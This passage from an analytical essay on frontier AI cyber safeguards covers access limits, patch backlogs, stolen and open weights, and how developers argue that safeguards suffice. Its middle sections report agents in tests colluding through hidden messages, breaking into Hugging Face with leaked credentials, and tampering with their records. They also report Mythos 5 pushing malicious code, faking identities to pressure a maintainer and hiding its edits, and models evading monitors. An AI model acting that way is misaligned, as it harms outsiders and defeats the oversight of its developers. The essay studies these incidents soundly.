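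This split gives the public most of the model's value while reserving its most dangerous uses for vetted partners. But it also makes the restriction on Mythos 5 only as strong as Fable 5's safeguards. Anyone who completely defeats those safeguards has, in effect, Mythos 5, however carefully its partners were vetted. By contrast, outsiders had no version of Mythos Preview to jailbreak, so to reach it they had to get into a partner's systems or Anthropic's.

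### Did the US government restrict GPT-5.6 Sol?

The Trump administration asked OpenAI to limit access to its next model, and OpenAI agreed. On 25 June, Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported, citing an unnamed source, that two White House offices wanted the model limited to a small set of government-approved partners. OpenAI confirmed the request the next day in a blog post that Cybersecurity Dive quotes, but said such a process should not "become the long-term default" because it kept the best tools from defenders and others.

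Nobody published the criteria for approval. WIRED's *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here’s Why You Can’t Use Them* reports that OpenAI sent the government a list of customers and received feedback on it, and that OpenAI executives said they couldn't share how the White House made its decisions. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that the administration lifted the restrictions after the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested GPT-5.6. OpenAI released the model broadly on 9 July, about two weeks after the limited preview began.

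Anthropic had less choice, because in June the Commerce Department ordered it to get licences before giving its two most advanced models to any foreign person, including foreigners living in the United States. Anthropic couldn't quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it disabled both models for everyone, according to Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*. This appears to be the same suspension of Fable 5 that the previous account attributed to a jailbreak. Both explanations can be true if the jailbreak prompted the order.

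The two-week restriction on GPT-5.6 Sol mainly allowed more time for testing. It may have been worthwhile if officials could have found a problem serious enough to change the release. But two weeks is too short for most software owners to find and fix flaws in their software, so this case is weak evidence that government approval helps defenders get ahead of attackers.

### Fewer users, but more help for each

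In the earlier formula, access limits mainly reduce N, the number of attempts. But for the people a developer admits, the limits also raise p, the chance of getting the model's help, often to close to 1. The argument then depends on who those people are, how well they protect their accounts and whether the developer would notice misuse.

The invented hospital example from the first section shows how much this can matter. With safeguards, the strong model added $40 million of expected harm a year. Suppose the developer also opens a trusted programme with 5,000 accounts, and attackers control ten of them through fraud, theft or a dishonest employee. Each of those accounts makes ten attempts on hospitals a year and gets the model's help 90% of the time. The programme adds

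100 × 0.9 × 0.2 × $10 million = $180 million

which is more than four times the harm from all the ordinary users. If attackers control only one account, the figure falls to $18 million. The outcome depends on whether one trusted account in 500 is bad or one in 5,000, and a developer can't learn that from a jailbreak test.

OpenAI's threat model for Astra includes both stolen accounts and trusted users who go beyond their approved scope. The hardware keys address the most obvious kind of account theft, but they do nothing about an insider or an applicant with bad intentions who uses their real identity. An approved organisation may also have thousands of employees. OpenAI keeps Daybreak off by default and lets administrators turn it on for particular people, but this leaves some of the vetting to the customer.

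When announcing these programmes, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic reported how many applicants it had rejected, how many trusted accounts attackers had taken over, or how often an audit had found a partner working outside its permitted scope. Banned users and distillers have opened accounts by the thousand, so it would be very useful to know how often a red team could get false applicants approved. Without that figure, the claim that access limits keep attackers out is plausible for the about 200 large Glasswing partners but much harder to assess for a programme that takes individual applications.

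### Do defenders gain time?

Both companies also argue that restricting access to a model at first lets defenders find and fix flaws before attackers have anything similar. Anthropic wrote in a May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), that the programme helps important defenders gain "an asymmetric advantage". OpenAI has similarly said that defenders have less and less time to prepare.

The window depends on how soon attackers can get an equivalent model elsewhere. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models like Mythos Preview within six to twelve months. GPT-5.5 had already matched Mythos Preview on the British tests within about three weeks of Mythos Preview's announcement, although OpenAI's safeguards restricted public access to those skills. In August, OpenAI's president, Brockman, wrote in *The Defender's Window* that companies had released open-weight models with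 cyber capabilities "only a few months behind the frontier". A head start of a few months to a year therefore seems realistic.

A flaw stops being useful to attackers only after someone has found, checked, reported and fixed it, and users have installed the fix. A head start helps defenders most if they can complete these steps before it ends. Anthropic (2026) publishes a dashboard that tracks most of these steps for the flaws its models have found in open-source software.

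| Stage, as of 2 November 2026 | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidate flaws | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

Anthropic sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reports directly to maintainers without outside review, so some of those reports may be false alarms. Maintainers had patched about 12% of the reported flaws and fewer than 2% of the candidates.

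Critics have used a lower figure. Poireault's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reported that only 217 flaws had been fixed after seven months. VulnCheck, a company that sells vulnerability data, got this number by counting the findings marked as fixed in Anthropic's disclosure ledger, a public list that accompanies the dashboard. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) adds that Anthropic had recorded nearly 12,000 new findings and only 15 new fixes since September.

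The ledger and the dashboard have disagreed for months. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) found 202 fixes in the ledger in early September, when the dashboard showed 421. Over the next two months, the dashboard added 208 fixes and the ledger added 15. The dashboard is probably the better measure because it includes patches that maintainers released without replying to Anthropic, but the company should explain the difference. Schneier, a prominent security writer, had already complained in June, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, that Anthropic was asking the public to trust its figures without releasing the details.

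Even the higher count leaves a large gap. At the pace of September and October, maintainers would need more than three years to patch the remaining 4,458 reported flaws, even if no new reports arrived. Some of those reports are wrong or trivial, so the true backlog is smaller. Among findings that both Claude and a maintainer had rated by September, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while maintainers rated only 51.3% that way. VulnCheck also reports that the maintainers of curl, a widely used data-transfer tool, decided that 19 of 34 published reports did not describe vulnerabilities. Mistaken reports take maintainers' time away from real flaws.

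### Anthropic's answer

When Anthropic reported in May that maintainers had patched 75 of 530 serious flaws, it gave three reasons for the low number. Most reports were still within the 90 days that maintainers normally get before the details become public. Some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it, so Anthropic's count probably left out some patches. And maintainers were so overloaded that some had asked Anthropic to slow down.

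The 90-day explanation was still partly plausible in November, because about half of the reports had gone out since early September, judging by the ledger that Garrity counted. But even if all 629 patches were for older reports, maintainers would have patched only about a quarter of those reports. Overload explains more of the gap, and Anthropic concedes that it is a "genuine problem". Anthropic says that finding flaws has become easy and that the limit is now the human work of checking and fixing them.

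Anthropic's better answer is that the dashboard leaves out most of Glasswing. Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Glasswing* that it covers only open-source software, so flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and fix in their own products don't appear. Anthropic reported in May that partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in their software, but it gave no total for fixes. The clearest result comes from Mozilla, which found and fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 in Firefox 148. Mozilla could fix the flaws itself and send the update to users.

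Companies can make similar progress without a restricted model. In three weeks, customers of Anthropic's Claude Security used Opus 4.7, which anyone could buy, to patch more than 2,100 flaws in their own code. Those flaws may have been less serious than the ones Mythos Preview finds. Still, how quickly a flaw gets fixed seems to depend at least as much on who owns the code as on which model found the flaw.

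Using more AI isn't yet a simple way to remove the bottleneck. Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet, in *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, asked GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, with trusted-access settings, to patch six serious and complex flaws. Both models produced few complete fixes. Their patches often closed only some of the routes an attacker could use, or passed the tests without removing the cause. Six hard cases don't show how the models do on routine flaws, and newer models may do better, but given these results, maintainers can't just accept whatever patch comes with a report.

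Restricting access can still make sense when patching is slow. A general release in April would have given attackers Mythos Preview while all of these flaws were open, so even a few hundred fixes are a gain. If defenders need more time, that is a reason to delay general release further. But a developer controls only its own models, and rivals may end the defenders' head start by releasing similar ones before the backlog shrinks.

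Searching for flaws also creates a risk. Anthropic now holds thousands of candidate flaws that it has not yet reported, and anyone who stole that list would gain more than most jailbreaks could offer. Other people also find some of the same flaws. By September, maintainers had patched 18 of the published findings before Anthropic reported them, and by November the ledger marked about 1,650 as duplicates. Some of those may be repeats within Anthropic's own list, but the others suggest that attackers could find some of the flaws without access to the model.

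The evidence that defenders gained time is fairly good for large companies that fix their own software but weak for open-source projects run by volunteers. It doesn't yet show how many attacks the head start prevented.

### Who is left out?

Restricted access favours organisations that a developer already knows. A test based on harm to more than 100 million people selects large vendors and infrastructure companies.

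Anthropic can reply that everyone who uses a partner's software benefits when the partner fixes it, so a few well-chosen partners protect far more people than they employ. It also wrote in June that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. OpenAI accepts individuals on Daybreak Blue, and its *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) describes supplying its cyber models to other organisations through security companies. Ordinary models can also help small defenders a lot. When Brockman asked the public GPT-5.6 Sol to check a personal website, it found 13 weaknesses in about 15 minutes, then fixed them within an hour.

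These replies work well for common software and basic mistakes, but they don't help much with a system that only one small organisation uses, or with a lone researcher who needs Red. Wider access would help both, but every added account also gives attackers another way to gain access, so a developer can't fully answer the complaint about fairness without weakening its argument about safety.

Access also depends on where a defender lives. Woodward and Rogoyski argue that the June order showed this dependence to be a real risk, because businesses and government users even in allied countries lost their models without warning or any contractual remedy. They recommend that governments negotiate guarantees of access and keep alternatives, including open-weight models.

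A supporter of the order could argue that a short interruption does little harm and is justified if it keeps a dangerous model from hostile states. Woodward and Rogoyski themselves describe the danger to dependent countries as a future one, since basic security failures still account for most successful intrusions. The argument weakens as security teams build these models into their daily work. A hospital that relies on a model to sort its security alerts could lose it during an attack, and the attackers might be using a different model that no American order can switch off.

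## Which routes to serious cyber harm do misuse safeguards leave open?

Refusals, monitors, bans and access limits all act on a customer who asks for a model's help. Even if these safeguards worked perfectly, a model could still attack somebody without a user asking it to, a thief could run a stolen copy, or an attacker could download a comparable model from another company. An inability argument covers much more of this, because a model that can't break into well-defended systems can't do so for a thief or on its own initiative either. When the strongest models lacked that ability, the weaker ones anyone could download presumably lacked it too.

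### The agents that broke into Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents to measure its models' hacking skill on ExploitGym, the exploit-writing benchmark it later used for Astra. Within days, about 700 of the agents were attacking Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, although nobody at OpenAI had told them to.

OpenAI let three outside researchers study the agents' messages and transcripts on its premises for six days. Two were from METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier AI, and one was from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 95% of the agents involved were copies of an unreleased research model, and the rest were GPT-5.6 Sol with its cyber classifiers switched off for the test.

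The trouble started because an estimated 30 to 40% of ExploitGym's tasks are impossible, meaning the target can't be exploited through the flaw the agent has to use. Agents stuck on these tasks looked for ways to cheat, and some found that they could leave messages for one another, although OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. They soon worked out how to generate the hidden strings used as proof of success, but they expected the scoring software to check how they had obtained the strings. They hoped to learn how the scorer worked from records on Hugging Face of other ExploitGym runs.

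On 10 July one agent found working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet. By the next afternoon, agents were running their own code on the company's servers and moving through its network. More than 90% of the 533 agents active on the message board in that period quickly joined the attack. Their reasoning shows that they recognised it as out of scope and unethical, but wanted to help the other agents' research into cheating.

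Refusals and monitors might have prevented the incident, but account enforcement and trusted access could not have, because the account holder was OpenAI itself, running an authorised test. OpenAI wrote in September that, based on retrospective testing, it believed its production safeguards at the time would have prevented the incident. That is plausible, since those safeguards exist to block the kind of exploit work that ExploitGym involves. But a developer can't measure a model's full hacking skill with the safeguards on, so OpenAI could not have used them for this test. The claim has also not been independently confirmed, because the agreed scope of the outside investigation excluded the effectiveness of safeguards.

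The investigation had other limits. The researchers relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts. Because copies of the same model had joined the attack, they said they couldn't rule out that it had misled them. Some agents had also tampered with the records of their own actions, though the researchers found only small experiments of this kind.

Stricter isolation may not be enough to prevent similar incidents. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers doubt better security controls alone will prevent them as agents become more capable.

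### Mythos 5 and the open-source maintainer

Two weeks later, the AI Security Institute (AISI) discovered that agents in its own tests had attacked real people. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, seven models made 122 attempts at two cyber ranges, and in 10 of those attempts agents took 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports unauthorised actions in nine of Mythos 5's 43 attempts, about one in five.

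In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public open-source project, then created fake identities to pressure the maintainer into approving it. When someone challenged the submission in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm. AISI ended every run within an hour of its security alert, but the unauthorised activity had started three days earlier.

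The conditions were permissive. AISI had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, allowed internet access so that agents could download tools, and had not told them to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed. The faulty prompt doesn't explain every case, because in other runs the agent had what it needed to solve the task properly and still went out of bounds.

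Mythos 5 had described the people it targeted as simulated. If that was an honest mistake, clearer information should have stopped the attack. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested this by replaying the situation in a simulation and editing the model's summary of its earlier work. With 16 edits indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test, Mythos 5 continued the attack in every sample. When asked separately, it usually answered that the attack would harm a real person. The researchers then added a section telling it not to attack, and it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

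The researchers also built 100 simulated scenarios to test whether other models would do the same. In each, they gave the model a hacking challenge with a defined target and recorded whether it tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider instead.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason given for stopping short |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
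| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical barriers |

The two zeros in the table have different explanations. Opus 5.5 mostly reasoned that it should not attack, while GPT-5.5 mostly reasoned that it could not, so a more capable model with GPT-5.5's inclinations might well have attacked. The low rates for the newer Claude models are encouraging, but those models also suspected that they were in an alignment test (a test of whether a model behaves as its developers intend) much more often than Mythos 5, which raised that suspicion in only 2% of samples. Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell how much of the improvement came from better alignment and how much from recognising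 the test.

Anthropic found four other incidents in which Claude models got into outside systems during cyber evaluations, again without the usual safeguards. The testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it connected. The company scanned its other transcripts, used Claude to review the 9.2 million that were flagged, and found nothing else as serious.

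### Why Astra needed a second argument

OpenAI's public safeguard summary for GPT-5.3-Codex in February was about malicious users. For Astra, OpenAI also considered a second pathway to severe harm, unauthorised action by the model itself. This pathway applies to internal development as well as release.

A model that meets the definition of Critical can find and exploit unknown flaws in hardened systems without human help, so it doesn't need an attacker to direct it. Internal use matters because companies run models under development before any customers have access, often with fewer restrictions and closer to their own systems. In its August risk report, Anthropic similarly judges catastrophic harm from misaligned models to be more likely through its own use than through customers' use.

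The argument for the second pathway also needs different evidence. In the 2024 safety case template's terms, OpenAI needs both a trustworthiness argument that Astra will not try to attack and a control argument that monitors will stop it if it does. OpenAI runs automated checks on Astra's reasoning and actions, both inside the company and whenever customers let the model use tools. If a check finds a possibly unauthorised action, the task stops, or ChatGPT and Codex users may have to review the action before it goes ahead. The company also requires an alignment evaluation before staff can use such a model.

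OpenAI based one evaluation on the Hugging Face attack, adding decoy targets to the security infrastructure around the hardest ExploitGym tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, tried to reach the decoys in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra was also flagged about half as often as Sol for serious misaligned behaviour.

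AISI's 32% attack rate for Astra is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's rate of zero. The scenarios differed, and in 89% of AISI's runs Astra stated in its reasoning that the results it was getting were fabricated. That may be why it attacked, in which case 32% overstates the danger. But the attacks were outside its instructions either way, and Mythos 5 had also described its victims as simulated when they were real. OpenAI's result therefore shows that Astra did not attack in one kind of scenario, which is far from enough to show that it would generally stay within its instructions.

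The monitors have to compensate for this shortfall, and OpenAI concedes that Astra is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra was sometimes able to evade the monitors when OpenAI instructed it to. OpenAI has seen evasion mostly under such instructions, and its other tests suggest that Astra breaks restrictions less often than Sol. Still, a model that wrongly concludes that its target is simulated could mislead a monitor that reads its reasoning, even without intending to hide anything.

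### Where inability still counts

Because alignment and monitoring are both uncertain, a good deal still depends on what models can't do. For unauthorised action, the earlier formula becomes

expected harm = R × u × c × S

where R is the number of agent tasks, u is the chance that a task turns into a serious unauthorised attack, c is the chance that the attack succeeds, and S is the damage. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a company's models carry out 10 million long tasks a year and that one in a million turns into such an attack. That makes ten attacks. If a weak model succeeds 1% of the time, the company can expect one success per decade. A strong model that succeeds 30% of the time would have three a year without being any worse behaved. A monitor that stopped nine out of ten attacks would bring that down to 0.3 a year, still three times the weak model's rate.

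METR's review of Anthropic's August risk report also relies mainly on the models' limited capabilities. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as their best guess, that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned Anthropic models was low as of July. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and thought the report fell far short of ruling out misalignment with confidence.

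The review was fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it made no redactions and the conclusions did not change. Their agreement is useful mostly because of the reason they gave. Although Anthropic had conceded that Mythos-class models were dangerous in an attacker's hands, the argument that the models themselves posed a low risk still depended on inability.

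The two positions are compatible if they refer to different missing abilities. The first claim in Anthropic's argument is that its models are "unlikely to have strong covert capabilities" (roughly, the ability to do much harm without somebody noticing). A model can be excellent at writing exploits and still not be good enough at evasion to hide a long campaign from the company running it. Irregular's tests of OpenAI's models are consistent with this, since Astra scored no higher on evasion than GPT-5.3-Codex had seven months earlier.

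This inability argument could stop holding as quickly as the ones about hacking did. Anthropic acknowledges in its report that its models might have stronger covert capabilities than it believes, and that the relevant capabilities might change suddenly with scale. In AISI's scenarios, attack rates also rose from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol to Astra, though the last increase is harder to interpret because Astra doubted whether anything in the scenarios was real.

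### Stolen weights

The safeguards around a model, such as monitors meant to catch unauthorised actions, work only if the developer runs the model. A stolen copy, like published weights, runs without monitors, activation classifiers or bans, and a competent thief can train away its refusals.

A developer can repair its safeguards when someone publishes a jailbreak, but it can't recall a stolen model. A spy agency that stole one would probably keep it to itself, so there would be few attackers, but they would be skilled and well funded. If a criminal group put the weights online, anyone could download them. The theft could also happen months before release, when the developer has not yet written its safeguard argument for launch.

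OpenAI has tightened its security for this reason. In August, when it could no longer rule out Critical capability, OpenAI announced better protection and encryption of Astra's weights, isolated test environments, and limits on the networks and tools the model could reach. It paused internal work on Astra that didn't yet meet the new requirements. Its launch overview says it also encrypts the model's checkpoints. Anthropic's August report covers weight security in the same appendix as its sandboxes and its monitoring of internal use. That placement makes sense, because an AI agent could also steal the weights. During the Hugging Face incident, agents also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's internal software repositories.

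In its announcements, OpenAI names these measures but doesn't give the results of any attempt to defeat them or state what kind of attacker they should stop. Secrecy is reasonable because details would help thieves, but it leaves outsiders with much less evidence than the jailbreak tests provide, even though a single theft of the model weights would undo every misuse safeguard.

Tom's Hardware (2026) reports that outsiders have already gained access to the restricted Mythos model through a chain of breaches at third-party companies. They did not obtain its weights. That is a far better outcome for Anthropic, because a developer can cut off access once it discovers the intrusion. The case suggests that a company's protection of its model is only as good as its suppliers' security.

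### Open-weight models

Stolen weights are valuable only while they are better than what anyone can download. OpenAI's president estimated that open-weight models lag by only a few months, but didn't specify a test, and OpenAI had an interest in urging defenders to hurry. If cyber capabilities double every 4.7 months, as AISI estimated in February, a model three to six months behind would have between about 64% and 41% of the frontier's capability. The gap may be wider at times, because Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both exceeded that rate. A percentage also doesn't capture all-or-nothing abilities, such as whether a model can escape a particular browser's sandbox.

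Open models' lag behind frontier models is shorter than it looks for an attacker, because a frontier model may refuse to help, or its provider may block the answer or ban the account. A somewhat weaker open model that gives all the help it can could already be the better choice, especially for someone without the skill to find a jailbreak.

The publisher of an open-weight model can't use account enforcement or access limits, because users don't need an account and their requests never reach the publisher. Before publication, it can filter the training data, or test the model and withhold the weights if the model is too capable. After publication, it can remove the download but can't recall the copies people already have. Users can also train the model to stop refusing, so an inability argument is nearly the only one that can justify publishing the weights.

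If such a model appears, a rival's safeguards may change little. The invented hospital example shows how their value shrinks. Attackers make 1,000 attempts a year, which succeed 1% of the time without AI and 21% with a strong model. In the middle row below, attackers can also download an open model that raises their success rate to 11%, and anyone who fails to get the strong model's help uses the open one instead.

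| What attackers can download | Harm AI adds per year, strong model unsafeguarded | Harm AI adds per year, strong model safeguarded | Harm the safeguards prevent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing useful | $2 billion | $40 million | $1.96 billion |
| An open model half as helpful | $2 billion | $1.02 billion | $980 million |
| An equally good open model | $2 billion | $2 billion | $0 |

By the last row, the safeguards only inconvenience defenders.

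The reply is that the situation in the first row may last for some time, and safeguards prevent damage each month that it does. In this example, safeguards that hold for six months before an equal open model appears prevent about $980 million of damage. They may also lengthen the time before such a model appears. Zhipu, which publishes open-weight models, gave up trying to distil Fable's cyber skills. If Fable's safeguards had been as weak as those of Opus 4.6, Zhipu's next model might have been better at hacking.

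Delay is more useful if defenders use the time. If hospitals used a six-month delay to fix half the weaknesses that the open model would exploit, they could also halve the damage in every later year. Large companies that patch their own software can perhaps work that fast, but most open-source maintainers can't, given their backlog of unpatched flaws.

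## How does the burden of evidence change?

A developer that moves from an inability argument to a safeguard argument has to prove a different kind of claim, which needs different evidence and can fail in different ways.

| | Inability argument | Safeguard argument |
|---|---|---|
| What the developer must show | The model can't do what severe harm requires, even without safeguards | Attackers will rarely get dangerous help, or the developer will stop them before they do severe harm |
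| What counts as evidence | Failed capability tests after serious elicitation | Jailbreak tests, monitor recall, the speed of bans, checks on who gets access, and estimates of who will attack |
| What refutes it | One clear success at the dangerous task | Failures above some limit, which somebody first has to set |
| How long it stays valid | Until someone gets more out of the model, or the developer replaces it | Until the model, the monitor, the policy or the attackers' methods change |
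| Who can check it | Anyone with a version of the model that doesn't refuse | Mostly the developer, which holds the logs and account records |

### What would have blocked the release?

One clear success refutes an inability argument, but one jailbreak doesn't refute a safeguard argument, because the developer never claimed that jailbreaks were impossible. When red-teamers found six universal jailbreaks before the release of GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI called them "not blocking", citing their nature and the depth of its other safeguards, and promised to fix them. Layered defence is a legitimate reply, since a jailbreak alone wouldn't lead to severe harm if OpenAI banned the people using it before they got far. But the reply needs evidence that the other layers work, and OpenAI's summary includes no test of how quickly it bans people. It also gives no indication of how many jailbreaks would have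 been unacceptable.

It is also unclear what finding would have blocked Astra, because OpenAI announced its conclusion before testing was finished. On 1 September it announced that it believed Astra's safeguards sufficiently minimized the risk of severe harm, in a post that also described a new wave of red-teaming still under way. That belief may have been provisional, and OpenAI did add protections when its own search turned up jailbreaks.

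Developers could solve this by publishing failure conditions before they test. With invented numbers, a developer might commit to delaying or narrowing a release if

- a skilled team needs less than 100 hours to find a universal jailbreak that leaves the model's exploit-writing skill intact;
- a red team with such a jailbreak can run a simulated campaign for more than two days before the developer bans it;
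- the developer approves more than one in 50 false applications for trusted access.

The second condition matters most for OpenAI's argument, which relies on detection and bans once a jailbreak works.

Fixed conditions can be crude. A difference of about three successful attempts on CVE-Bench helped to separate a High model from one below High, which is too small a margin for such a big decision. A developer could argue that experts who weigh all the evidence will make better decisions. But a rule is most useful when the people applying it would rather reach a different answer. The same preset threshold also led OpenAI to treat GPT-5.3-Codex as High when it had no definitive evidence that the model was.

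Failure conditions also need enough testing, because a test in which every attempt fails is weaker evidence than it seems. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability q, the probability that all n attempts fail is (1 − q)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that q is below 1%, testers need about 300 failed attempts in a row. To be equally confident that q is below one in 10,000, they need about 30,000.

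The same arithmetic applies to hours of work. Anthropic's bug bounty for Fable 5 produced no universal jailbreak in an estimated 1,000 hours. If discoveries come at a steady average rate, that result is compatible, at the 95% level, with a rate as high as one universal jailbreak every 330 hours or so. After release, 100 equally skilled people who each spend 40 hours trying could then find as many as 12. The steady rate is a rough assumption, but the example shows how testers can find no jailbreak and users can still find one soon after release, without anyone having made a mistake.

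### Who has to prove what?

OpenAI's capability rule puts the burden of evidence on the developer before release. If OpenAI can't rule out that a model is High, it has to treat the model as High and apply the safeguards.

On paper, the burden stays there once the safeguards exist. Under OpenAI's framework, the Safety Advisory Group can recommend release if it is "confident" that the safeguards are enough. Otherwise it can ask for more tests, or propose stronger safeguards or a different kind of release. OpenAI's leadership can reject the group's advice, and a committee of the board oversees the decision.

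However, OpenAI does not apply "cannot rule out" to the safeguards. It acknowledged that GPT-5.3-Codex might have universal jailbreaks that nobody had found, but released the model. Testing cannot rule out an undiscovered jailbreak, so applying the rule strictly would forbid every release of a dangerous model, including to most defenders.

A less strict rule seems workable. A developer that can't rule out a jailbreak could assume one exists and show what would happen next. OpenAI already reasons this way when it measures capability by testing a model that almost never refuses. For safeguards, the rule would require evidence that monitoring and bans can stop an attacker who has a working jailbreak.

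After release, much of the burden of evidence moves to other people. OpenAI promises that if it finds "reasonable evidence" that its safeguards aren't working as expected, it will validate the information and review whether the safeguards are sufficient. Somebody has to produce that evidence first. OpenAI's own investigators may find it, but the outsiders who might (independent researchers, or companies that have been attacked) can't see the account records. OpenAI also promises only to review the safeguards, and doesn't commit in that passage to restricting the model during the review.

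The GPT-5.3-Codex system card contains an odd example of both defaults at once. The framework lists safeguards against misalignment as a requirement for large-scale internal use of a model with High cyber capability. In the card, OpenAI explained that this wording was ambiguous and that it had meant to require such safeguards only if the model also had long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without direction. OpenAI had no evidence that the model had this autonomy, but it conceded that it had no robust tests for it. It also conceded that its internal monitoring, which reviewed activity after the fact, wouldn't have been adequate for a Safeguards Report on internal use.

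OpenAI treated the model as High because it could not rule that out, but treated internal safeguards as not yet required because it had no evidence of long-range autonomy. The clarification may well describe what OpenAI always intended, but the company narrowed the requirement in the same document that first triggered it, which is uncomfortable. Five months later, agents in an internal OpenAI test broke into Hugging Face.

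The developer's incentives are another reason not to give it the benefit of the doubt. Fortune (2026) reported shortly before Astra's launch that OpenAI saw defensive cybersecurity sales as a critical revenue stream. The people who decide what "confident" requires therefore work for a company that earns money when they decide it can be confident in its safeguards, though this doesn't show that the company judged those safeguards dishonestly.

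### How low is "sufficiently minimized"?

OpenAI defines how large a severe harm is but not how unlikely it has to be. A cyberattack that does $200 billion of damage falls within the definition. If a model adds a one in 100 chance of such an attack each year, the added expected loss is $2 billion a year. If it adds a one in 10,000 chance, the added expected loss is $20 million a year. The phrase "sufficiently minimized", which OpenAI used for both GPT-5.3-Codex and Astra, could describe either risk.

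For Astra, OpenAI added a more concrete aim. Its safeguards "must robustly prevent" malicious users from developing exploits for unknown flaws in hardened critical systems, or from attacking hardened targets from start to finish. This is an improvement because a critic can look for cases where the safeguards failed to prevent either outcome. However, "robustly" is no more precise than "sufficiently".

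The standard can also change without any change to the safeguards. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group considers the baseline risk from other companies' models when it judges whether safeguards are sufficient. That is sensible, but it means that safeguards OpenAI judged too weak could become sufficient a month later because another company released a less protected model.

AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, a summary of its joint work with Clymer and colleagues, proposes that developers choose metrics to describe their safeguards, then set thresholds on them for a given level of risk. This is meant to replace "a patchwork of disconnected evidence" with a complete argument from test results to a release decision.

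Any number for the risk would be a guess, as Goemans and colleagues recognised when they chose a qualitative standard. But a developer can still be precise about what it measures. It could promise that a skilled team will need at least 100 hours to find a universal jailbreak, while admitting that it doesn't know exactly how much harm this prevents. Outsiders could then argue about whether 100 hours is enough.

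A better reply for OpenAI is that safeguards can also hinder defenders. A developer can nearly always lower the risk by blocking more requests, so "sufficient" has to allow for more than the lowest possible risk. OpenAI expected Astra's safeguards to create more friction at launch than it ultimately intended. It warned that they might interrupt defensive security work, long-running tasks, and even work with no obvious connection to cybersecurity. Interrupting defenders may also harm security by leaving flaws unfixed.

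This is a good reason to accept some risk, but it doesn't justify leaving the trade-off unstated. Suppose a stricter monitor would halve the number of attackers who get help and block another 20% of defenders' requests. Reasonable people could disagree about whether to adopt it, and "sufficiently minimize" gives them no basis for arguing either way. Trusted access complicates the choice because it lets a developer block more requests from the public while exempting the defenders it has checked.

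### Why capability tests still matter

Once a developer concedes that its model is dangerous, it may seem pointless to keep measuring how dangerous. But capability determines how strong the safeguards have to be. In the earlier formula, if H is the most added harm a developer will accept, the highest acceptable chance that an attacker gets help is

p = H / (N × Δ × S)

The invented hospital example had 400 attempts a year after safeguards deterred the rest, and $10 million of damage per success. With a limit of $40 million, the developer can tolerate these values of p:

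| Added chance that an attack succeeds (Δ) | Highest acceptable p |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10% |
| 0.2 | 5% |
| 0.4 | 2.5% |

If testers measure Δ as 0.2 when it is really 0.4, safeguards that let through 5% of attempts look adequate but allow twice as much harm as intended. Poor elicitation, which used to make a dangerous model look safe without safeguards, now makes weak safeguards look strong enough.

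Capability tests also show what the safeguards have to catch. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation used GPT-5.3-Codex to look for new bugs in open- and closed-source software. According to OpenAI, the model was still producing novel results after 50 million tokens and tens of hours of analysis. A monitor that checks one exchange at a time could miss the significance of such a long search, so a developer that knows this has reason to track activity over days.

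Developers also have to keep testing for inability, because a safeguard argument built for High capability depends on the model not being Critical. Apollo Research tested GPT-5.3-Codex's ability to sabotage AI research and noted that gains in this ability may reduce confidence in safety arguments that rely primarily on inability. The warning was about sabotage, but it applies equally to the inability claims that remain in a cyber safeguard argument.

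### When developers decided to wait

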